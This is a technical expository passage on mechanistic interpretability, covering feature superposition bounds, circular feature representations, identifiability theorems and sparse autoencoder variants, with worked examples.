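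Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions are enough to keep such sums small. They assumed that up to k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and that each feature has one fixed probe vector. Every reading must be within a tolerance ε of the true strength, for every combination of active features. They proved that, up to constants that depend on ε, a width of k² log N is enough and a width of (k²/log k) log(N/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once.

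The first half of the proof shows that if all overlaps are below ε/k, then k active features contribute less than ε in total. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width reaches roughly (k/ε)² log N.

The second half has to rule out cleverer arrangements, in which the probe vectors differ from the representation vectors. It uses an N × N table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature, whose rank (number of independent rows) cannot exceed d. If d is too small, a theorem by Alon implies that every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, then shows that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to receive interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these features must shift the probe's reading in the same direction, and activating those k together produces an error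 above ε.

Compressed sensing, an older field of mathematics, provides a more powerful decoder. It chooses the set of strengths with the smallest total size among all those that could have produced h. For suitable directions, this recovers the strengths exactly with a width of about k log(N/k). Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the required width, instead of nearly quadrupling it. The decoder must be given the directions, and finding them in a trained network is a separate problem.

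Linear readings matter because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. It then applies a nonlinear function, but Garg and colleagues showed that adding such a function and a constant to each probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. The ReLU could still help a great deal in the one-neuron example because R² there was an average, dominated by inputs with at most one feature on, whereas the theorem requires accuracy on every combination of features.

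With either decoder, the number of features can grow exponentially with the layer's width as long as k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed. These results support the idea that a layer can store far more features than it has neurons, and they suggest that the main limit is how many it can use at once.

Requiring every combination to work may also be too strict. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers random directions and a set of active features chosen independently of them. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. Twenty overlaps of 0.016 typically sum to about √20 × 0.016 = 0.07, not 0.31. Vompa proves that a width proportional to k log N is enough to read such a set linearly with high probability.

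The difference is large. With a million features, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 3,100 for a 99% chance of working on a given set of active features. The random construction by Garg and colleagues needs a width of about 103,000 for a 99% chance of working on every set. Most of the extra width is needed to handle the worst combinations.

The directions in a trained network aren't necessarily random, though. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps a decoder when they occur together, but that the decoder must recover an unfamiliar combination from a phrase such as "Christmas in July". It may recover such combinations less well than the guarantee for random directions suggests.

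### Circles and curves

So far, each feature has had a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argued that some features need at least two. Such a feature must not split into simpler ones when its coordinates are rotated and shifted. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, because each can then be its own feature. A list of dog breeds also fails, because the breeds are never active together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split in either of these ways.

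They found candidates by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, an older language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a more capable model, also had circles for the days and months. Real data satisfy the definition only to some degree, but the three GPT-2 groups still ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score.

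The researchers then tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly, and 125 of 144 similar problems about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore contains most of the information about the day that the model uses to answer. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

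Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the corresponding version of the hypothesis as

h = V_1 z_1 + V_2 z_2 + … + noise,

where V_i is a small set of directions and z_i is a list of coordinates within it. For a weekday, z_i could have two entries that give its position on the circle. The activation is still a sum of contributions from different features, and a feature with one direction is just the simplest case.

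*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated shape in how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model must track the number of characters since the last break, although it receives only tokens. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the count is represented along a single direction.

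Changing the activation only within these six dimensions, from the average for one count to the average for another, changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would use too many dimensions, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would not separate them well enough.

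Ten dictionary latents covered the curve. Each was active over a range of character counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and usually two were active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten latents and the single curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. If features are supposed to vary independently, the curve is the better unit. A line cannot be both 40 and 90 characters long, so the latents for those ranges are not independent.

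### One circular feature, or twelve simple ones?

Prieto and colleagues offer a different explanation for the circles. They divided Wikipedia text into passages, recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct these yes-or-no lists. This setup makes each month a separate feature and gives the network no other information about the calendar. The network's directions for the twelve months still formed a circle when it had 1,000 dimensions.

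The circle comes from the data. Months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages, and the raw word lists already form a circle when projected onto their two main directions of variation. The network keeps this arrangement because overlap can be useful when features are correlated. For example, when "December" partly activates the reading for "Christmas", that activation is often correct. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It also allows smaller weights, so training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) encourages it.

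In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the arrangement of the features depended on the number of dimensions available. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, as in the one-neuron example. With twelve, each feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others. A circular layout is therefore weak evidence for a single circular feature, because separate features can produce the same layout when heavily compressed.

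The dispute also depends partly on whether the positions between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that, in Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this further, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar shifts. But clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

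They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. As a prompt became less certain between two days, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it into the gap between them.

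Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that weekdays are already discrete, so a quantity such as colour might behave differently. Their result fits the account by Prieto and colleagues, in which the positions between the states don't have to mean anything. But it doesn't show that the seven days are seven independent features. Experiments by Engels and colleagues show that the model uses the plane to identify the day, which could be true whatever caused the circle to form.

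Whether to count one feature or several depends on what the layer represents. A passage can mention June, July or both, so the months in the word lists are separate features that can vary independently. In "Two days from Monday", the token names exactly one day, so Monday and Tuesday are two values of one property, just as Python and C are two values for the language of a line of code. Prieto and colleagues make a related distinction between features that encode presence and features that encode a value, which they use to explain why structured layouts can also arise when features are uncorrelated.

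## Can independently varying features be recovered from data alone?

Researchers must estimate feature directions from data, and several sets of features may fit the data equally well. Features are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one set, apart from differences in order, sign and scale. Scale is ignored, for example, because doubling a feature's strength and halving the length of its direction vector leaves every activation unchanged.

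### Two Gaussian factors

Suppose that two factors determine every picture in a collection: an object's size, z_1, and its brightness, z_2, both measured relative to the average. The factors are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z_1, z_2) = (1/2π) exp(−(z_1² + z_2²)/2),

which depends only on the distance of the point (z_1, z_2) from the origin. Now rotate the points by any angle θ:

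u_1 = z_1 cos θ − z_2 sin θ

u_2 = z_1 sin θ + z_2 cos θ.

Rotation preserves distances, so u_1 and u_2 have the same joint density and are also independent. At 45 degrees, each mixes size and brightness equally. A process that starts from u_1 and u_2, rotates them back and then draws the picture would produce the same collection, so we could not tell from any number of pictures which pair of factors is the true one.

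Most other distributions lack this symmetry. Suppose each factor is zero on 95% of inputs and takes varied values on the rest. Out of 10,000 points, about 9,025 lie at the origin, 950 lie on one of the two axes and 25 lie elsewhere, so a plot of the data shows a cross. Rotating the factors tilts the cross, which reveals the angle. If the mixing is linear, so that h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2, the arms of the cross lie along w_1 and w_2, and the plot shows both directions even if they are not perpendicular.

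Factors don't have to be sparse to leave such a mark. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are compared with a Gaussian, for which it is zero. If both factors have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, the mixture z_1 cos θ + z_2 sin θ has excess kurtosis

κ (cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ).

The excess kurtosis equals κ along either true axis and κ/2 halfway between them. We can therefore find the axes by searching for the directions with the most extreme kurtosis, unless the factors are Gaussian, in which case it is zero in every direction.

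### When the mixing is not linear

Pixels are not a linear mixture of size, position and lighting. For such data, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that even non-Gaussian factors leave no usable mark. Let z consist of d > 1 independent factors with density p(z) = p(z_1) p(z_2) … p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps T such that

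- T(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂T_i(z)/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second condition means that changing any one of the original factors changes all the new ones, so the two sets are completely entangled. To construct such a map, we can turn any factors into Gaussians and reuse the rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, the probability of drawing a smaller value. The ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
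2. Replace each rank by the value that has this rank in a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian factors, using a rotation that mixes all of them.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose two factors are already uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) in step 2, (0.91, 0.91) in step 3 and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. Raising only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises both new factors. T stretches the points so that they still fill the original square evenly, whereas a plain rotation would tilt the square.

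If one process draws pictures from factors z, another can draw the same pictures from T(z) by first undoing T. A method given only the pictures cannot distinguish the two processes, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors. The theorem as stated does not cover factors that are exactly zero most of the time, because they have no density, but it does cover factors that are only very close to zero.

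The authors left open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Success then depends on assumptions about both the method and the data, which they argued researchers should state.

### Twelve thousand models

In 2019, the leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns a picture into a short code, giving a mean and a variance for each entry, and its decoder redraws the picture from a random sample of that code. The beta-VAE minimises

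reconstruction error + β × KL,

where KL measures how far the code's distribution is from independent standard Gaussians. Raising β above 1 limits how much information the code can carry and pushes its entries towards independence. AnnealedVAE relaxes the limit gradually during training, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between entries, and two versions of DIP-VAE penalise any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and an independent one.

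Locatello and colleagues compared these six methods on seven datasets of simple pictures, such as cars and coloured shapes, with known factors. Every method used the same convolutional architecture and a code with ten entries. They trained each method on each dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. A model with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. The researchers could not identify the good models without labels, because reconstruction error and similar measures showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. When they chose settings on one dataset and used them on another, the result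 matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when they kept the same dataset and score.

These percentages depend on the six penalty strengths the researchers fixed in advance, and the theorem does not predict them. A method might have done better with other strengths. But the experiment undermined the practice of reporting a method's best run as evidence that it disentangles features, because nobody could have identified that run without labels.

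### Information that breaks the tie

In the Gaussian example, a single picture labelled with its exact size and brightness would be enough to determine the angle θ. More complicated mixing needs more labels, but often still a small number compared with the data. However, someone must name and measure the factors in advance, so labelling cannot be used to find a feature that nobody has thought of.

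Interventions instead require control over the process. If we increase an object's size and know that nothing else changed, we can identify the size axis as the direction in which the point (u_1, u_2) moves, (cos θ, sin θ). Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Liu for functions that add up separate responses to several directions. Under certain conditions, an algorithm that can choose the inputs recovers these directions from noisy outputs, even if there are more directions than dimensions. Researchers can also choose inputs to a trained network, but they usually fit dictionaries to whatever activations a body of text produces.

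Pairs of inputs can reveal the underlying factors without labels or control over which factor changes. For example, each pair of pictures might differ in either size or brightness, without our knowing which. If we plot each picture as a point, the differences between paired points form a cross along the true axes, even if the factors themselves are Gaussian. Neighbouring frames of a video are a natural source of such pairs, since few things change from one frame to the next. This approach assumes that the other factors stay fixed and that no two factors always change together.

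### Sparse autoencoders on differences

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, applied this idea to language models. One of their examples pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three properties change, while the shape and the object stay the same. If activations are linear in the features, h = W f, where the columns of W are the feature directions, then the difference between two activations is

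Δh = W Δf.

Features that do not change have a zero in Δf and do not affect Δh. The model may have far more features than dimensions, but the method only has to separate those that change in some pair. An encoder maps Δh to a code, and a decoder rebuilds Δh from it. Both are linear apart from added constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero entries in the code. In practice, it limits the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

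Joshi and colleagues proved that this recovers the changing features up to order and scale, under four conditions:

- Activations are linear in the features.
- The directions of the changing features are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than dimensions.
- The changes in the data span all these features.
- For any two of these features, some pairs change one and not the other, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

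The fourth condition is weaker than statistical independence and close to causal independence. Two features may be strongly correlated, and most features may change in every pair, as long as different features stay fixed in different pairs.

The proof first shows that, without a limit on sparsity, perfect reconstruction only ensures that the code is an invertible linear mixture of the true changes. It then shows that the limit excludes every code whose entries combine different changes. For example, suppose 40% of pairs change only the language of a text, 40% change only the gender of the person it describes, and 20% change both. The true code has 0.4 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.2 nonzero entries on average. Rotating it by 45 degrees makes both entries nonzero on almost every pair, which raises the average to 2. If language and gender always changed together, the average would be 2 for both codes,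 and the limit would not exclude the rotated one.

The researchers tested the method on final-layer activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They measured how well the code's entries correlated with known concepts, where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma, when two concepts were correlated, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders. A direction for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects.

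On more realistic data, the advantage was often small. For prompts about refusing requests, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.90. These experiments also departed from the theorem, which requires a code with exactly one entry per changing feature and the correct limit on sparsity. Nobody knows either number for ordinary text, so the researchers used as many entries as the activation has dimensions. Making the code larger than the number of changing features substantially lowered its match with known concepts, although it improved steering. If the pairs are random sentences from a broad collection, far more features may change than the layer has dimensions, which would violate the second condition.

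### When is a sparse code unique?

The impossibility theorem is less of an obstacle to recovering features from a trained network's activations than from pixels. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, the network has already undone the nonlinear part of the mixing, and its activations are a linear mixture of sparse features. But when there are more features than dimensions, this mixture cannot simply be inverted. Both the dictionary of directions and the code that specifies how strongly each direction is active on a given input then need to be unique.

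Even when the dictionary is known, an activation may have more than one code. In the earlier example, (2, 2) equals both 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1). *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical condition for uniqueness for sparse autoencoders. Codes with at most m active entries are unique if the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2m. If two different codes of this kind produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which a spark above 2m rules out. The three directions in the example have a spark of 3, so codes with one active entry are unique, but codes with two are not.

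Finding the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, used a simpler condition based on μ, the largest overlap between any two directions of length 1. Codes with at most K active entries are unique if

K < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

They used K = 20, so the guarantee requires μ to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. Their dictionary had 65,536 directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, so by the lower bound from the previous section, μ is at least 0.020. Even the best possible arrangement of directions would therefore barely meet the condition, and a single pair of related latents with an overlap of 0.03 would violate it. The codes might still be unique, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

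Miller and colleagues penalized overlaps when training the dictionary, then adapted the language model to work with it. The penalty reduced the total squared overlap in random samples of latents without a significant loss of accuracy on mathematics problems. Overlaps were highest without the penalty, so latents do not become orthogonal on their own. The results show that a model can work with a more orthogonal dictionary, but not that an unmodified model's features are nearly orthogonal. The researchers also reported only the total overlap, whereas the guarantee depends on the largest one.

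### When do the data determine the dictionary?

Compressed sensing requires known directions, so in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt and colleagues instead use sparse coding, which estimates the directions and the codes together.

Recovery provably succeeds under certain conditions. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that individual factors are recoverable from polysemantic activations if the factors are sparse and the true directions satisfy the spark condition. In a different setting, it proves that each neuron comes to encode a single factor if the layer has exactly enough neurons, non-negative activations and a limited energy budget. The earlier example of cats and cars suggests why non-negativity matters. Rotating their two directions by 45 degrees moved the car direction to (−0.71, 0.71), which a layer that cannot produce negative numbers could not use. *Taming Polysemanticity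 in LLMs* (2025) proves that one training algorithm recovers all the features if the activations follow the paper's statistical model, which allows more features than dimensions.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, asked for less. Instead of recovering the true features, they wanted two training runs to arrive at nearly the same dictionary and codes. Agreement does not make the features true, but runs that disagree cannot both be right. For a dictionary D and any code c built from latents that are active on either of two inputs, they require

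(1 − δ) ‖c‖² ≤ ‖D c‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖c‖²

for a small δ. The left-hand inequality stops such combinations from cancelling out, which is how one activation could have two codes. Classical theory imposes this condition on every possible combination, while Nelson and colleagues need it only for combinations that occur in the data. They also assume that the latents appear in varied enough company, and that the reconstruction error is small on almost every input. The differences between runs then shrink to zero as that error does.

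Researchers can estimate how well a trained dictionary meets this condition. One version of the autoencoder gave almost identical results across runs on artificial data. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, it had a lower reconstruction error than a standard autoencoder but was less consistent across runs. The researchers attribute this to difficulties in training rather than to limits of the architecture.

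### Low error without the right features

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that good reconstruction is not enough to identify features. They assumed that activations are sums of sparse, non-negative features along fixed directions, and still found solutions with zero reconstruction error in which no latent matched any feature.

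For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents read the activation along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both latents respond to both features, but a decoder that inverts these readings still reconstructs each feature perfectly, using directions of about (2.86, −2.14) and (−2.14, 2.86). This solution uses two active latents for each feature when one would be enough, so a strict enough sparsity limit would rule it out. If only one latent can be active at a time, it can reconstruct a single feature perfectly only if its decoder direction matches the feature's direction.

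Training can fail even under that limit. In an example by Tang and colleagues, one latent reads both features along (1, 1) and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second latent never activates. The total squared error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error, so training may get stuck there. The example reproduces two familiar faults of real dictionaries: latents with several meanings and latents that never activate. Tang and colleagues propose tying some latents to known feature directions, which brings back a form of labelling. Their analysis applies when features are very rare, with at most one active per input on average, whereas the autoencoders in the experiments above allowed 20 or 40 active latents.

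*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, solves directly for the best possible autoencoder and finds that, in its model, standard autoencoders weaken some features and lose others unless the true features are extremely sparse. Adding latents or increasing sparsity helps only up to a point. Tang and colleagues note that this line of theory covers only autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share their weights. Both negative results show that low reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary has recovered the true features, though neither implies that every dictionary fitted to a real network has failed.

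### Assumptions that nobody has checked

The positive theorems give conditions that a language model would have to meet for its features to be recoverable. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) observes that most sparse autoencoders assume an exact linear relation between features and activations. The curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this assumption only if we describe it with many overlapping latents. Several of the theorems also depend on the number of features and the number active at once, both of which are unknown.

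The variety of the data is also difficult to check. A theorem may require that any two features sometimes occur separately, but testing this for undiscovered features would require the list of features that the method is supposed to produce. A large and varied body of text makes the assumption more plausible for common features than for rare ones.

The limits on overlap may conflict with how networks store related features. Joshi and colleagues point out that classical guarantees need nearly uncorrelated directions, while concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated by nature. Researchers can measure the overlaps within a fitted dictionary, but the theorems' limits apply to the overlaps between the network's own feature directions. Shi and colleagues note that giving a latent a recognisable label does not show that a theorem's assumptions hold.

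## How are features extracted from a trained network?

The easiest features to look for are those that someone has already named, because researchers can use labels to find them. Without labels, researchers have to rely on assumptions about sparsity and overlap.

### Looking for a property named in advance

A linear probe needs inputs with labels, such as photographs marked for whether they show cat ears. Researchers record the activation h for each photograph and choose a vector w and a constant b so that

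w · h + b

predicts the label as accurately as possible. They then test the probe on new photographs. As we saw, high accuracy does not show that the network uses the property. It doesn't even show that training produced the representation, since, as Shi and colleagues note, many properties of the input are already linearly readable in networks with random weights.

A simpler method subtracts the average activation without the property from the average activation with it. The result, a mean-difference direction, depends heavily on what else differs between the two groups. Suppose, as before, that ears lie along (1, 0) and whiskers along (0.6, 0.8), each with strength 1 when present. Of 100 photographs with ears, 90 also show whiskers, while only 10 of the 900 without ears do. The mean difference is then

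(1, 0) + (90/100 − 10/900) × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1.53, 0.71),

which points 25 degrees away from the ears and towards the whiskers. If whiskers were equally common in both groups, the result would be exactly (1, 0).

An accurate probe for ears would instead find a multiple of (1, −0.75), the vector that measured ears without interference in the earlier example. But the layer stores ears along a different direction, so adding this vector to an activation to strengthen the ears would also weaken the whiskers. A probe is therefore better for detecting a property, and a mean difference from balanced data is better for changing one. However, mean differences miss any property that changes the spread of the activations but not their average.

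Mean differences can form a dictionary if there are enough named properties. Shi and colleagues describe one that Makelov and others built for GPT-2, on a task in which the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. Makelov and others used properties that earlier research had found to matter for this task. For each value of a property, they calculated an offset by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for that value. They then rebuilt the activation for a sentence by adding the offsets for its properties to the overall average. The rebuilt activations preserved the model's behaviour on the task, and removing this part of the activation removed the behaviour. Editing two of the offsets had much the same effect as inserting the activation from a different sentence.

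A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, which tests whether a property is concentrated in them. In a 2023 study summarised by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and others looked for more than 100 properties in the Pythia language models. In middle layers, single neurons detected contexts such as French text or program code. But removing one neuron that detected French raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a property very well and still contribute little to the model's predictions, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

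### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find properties that nobody has thought to name. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at a particular layer, and record the activation h there for every token in a large body of text.
2. The encoder computes a strength for each latent: z_i = ReLU(u_i · h + b_i).
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents' directions: ĥ = c + z_1 d_1 + … + z_M d_M. The number of latents, M, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions.
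4. Gradient descent adjusts u_i, b_i, d_i and c to reduce the average loss, while the network itself stays fixed.

The loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_M).

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, favours codes with few active latents, and λ sets its weight. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but this number changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Each direction d_i must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Templeton and colleagues solved the same problem by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

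For example, suppose that a layer with two neurons stores ears along (1, 0), whiskers along (0.6, 0.8) and snow along (−0.6, −0.8), and that three latents have learned these directions. A photograph with ears at strength 1 and whiskers at strength 2 has the activation h = (2.2, 1.6). With c = 0, the encoder gives:

| Latent | u_i | b_i | u_i · h + b_i | z_i | d_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | (1, −0.75) | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (1, 0) |
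| Whiskers | (0, 1.25) | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Snow | (0, −1.25) | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The decoder then computes

ĥ = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 1.52).

The squared error is 0.16² + 0.08² = 0.032. If λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4, so the loss is 1.432.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the activations' variance. The researchers judged training runs by their loss. They found that a lower loss tended to go with more interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure.

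### Giving the latents names

Training produces numbered latents without names. To find out what latent 31,164,353 represents, Templeton and colleagues ranked texts by how strongly they activated it and looked at the top 20, which mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers give the strongest examples to a language model, which writes a description. The researchers then check whether the description predicts when the latent is active.

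Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested each description on four passages that activated the latent and four that did not. If r₊ is the fraction of active passages that match the description and r₋ is the fraction of inactive passages that do not, the score is

2 r₊ r₋ / (r₊ + r₋).

A vague description such as "English prose" might match all four active passages but also three of the inactive ones, and would then score 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. If only the active passages counted, it would score 1.

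Such a score is still weak evidence of sensitivity. If a concept appears in one passage in a thousand, four randomly chosen inactive passages will almost never contain it, so the test will rarely include cases that the latent misses.

### Strengths that come out too low

In the numerical example, the biases of −0.1 make both active strengths too low. Setting the biases to zero would give a perfect reconstruction, but the loss would rise from 1.432 to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, all of it from the penalty. Training therefore favours strengths that are too low, a fault known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which one latent has to reproduce the value 1 and λ = 1. If the latent's strength is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 1/2.

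Their Gated autoencoder separates the question of whether a latent is active from the question of how strongly. It takes two readings of the activation along the same encoder direction, g_i and m_i, with different scales and constants:

z_i = ReLU(m_i) if g_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty applies only to the positive part of g_i, so lowering the strength m_i no longer reduces the penalty. The on-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the loss also includes the error of a second reconstruction that uses the positive values of g_i as strengths. This term trains the switch to turn on for latents that help reconstruct the activation.

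In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated autoencoders typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary autoencoders to have a similar effect on the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation. Correcting the strengths of an ordinary autoencoder's latents while keeping their directions produced only a small part of this gain, so most of it came from better directions. Human raters who did not know which method had produced each latent found the Gated ones slightly more interpretable, by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26).

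The JumpReLU autoencoder achieves a similar separation with a threshold θ_i for each latent. It leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds θ_i and sets it to zero otherwise. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 also suppresses weak readings, but it reduces a reading of 2 to 1.5, whereas a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 leaves it at 2. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders by penalizing the number of active latents directly. Because this number has no useful gradient, they used a substitute gradient during training. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions were more accurate than those of other recent designs at the same sparsity. The Gated and JumpReLU designs are closely related, because two readings along a shared direction are equivalent to one reading with a threshold.

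### Setting the number of active latents

A penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, so researchers must try several values of λ to get the number of active latents they want. Makhzani and Frey's TopK autoencoders, which Gao and others scaled up for language models about a decade later, remove the penalty and keep the k highest readings for each activation. But every activation then receives the same number of latents, whether it comes from a full stop or a line of dense code. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of latents per activation at k, by keeping the n × k highest readings across a batch of n activations.

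Suppose one token has readings of 5, 4 and 3, another has readings of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and k = 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 1 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. The drawback of both methods is that a latent can switch off when other readings change, even if its own reading stays the same. In this example, TopK drops a reading of 3 on the first token but keeps a reading of 0.5 on the second.

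Large dictionaries also contain many dead latents, which almost never activate. If a latent's reading is negative for every activation, its strength is always zero, so small changes to its weights have no effect on the loss and it cannot recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary and 65% in their largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

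Gao and others dealt with dead latents by adding an auxiliary loss. It trains dead latents to reconstruct h − ĥ, the error left after the active latents have reconstructed the activation, which gives the dead latents a gradient. They also initialized each latent with the same encoder and decoder direction. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in large dictionaries without such measures, while with them only 7% died in a dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

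Matryoshka autoencoders make each nested part of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on its own, to keep specific latents from taking over from general ones.

### Large variations that the model ignores

All of these designs are trained to reproduce the activation, so they prioritize the directions that vary most. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 1, replacing the first with its average adds 100 units of squared error, while replacing the second adds 1. This is true even if only the second direction affects the model's output.

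Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore judged the reconstruction by its effect on the model's output. They replaced h with ĥ, ran the rest of the model and used the loss

KL(ŷ, y) + φ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_M).

Here y is the model's original probability distribution over the next token, ŷ is the distribution after the replacement, and KL measures how much the two differ. The constant φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

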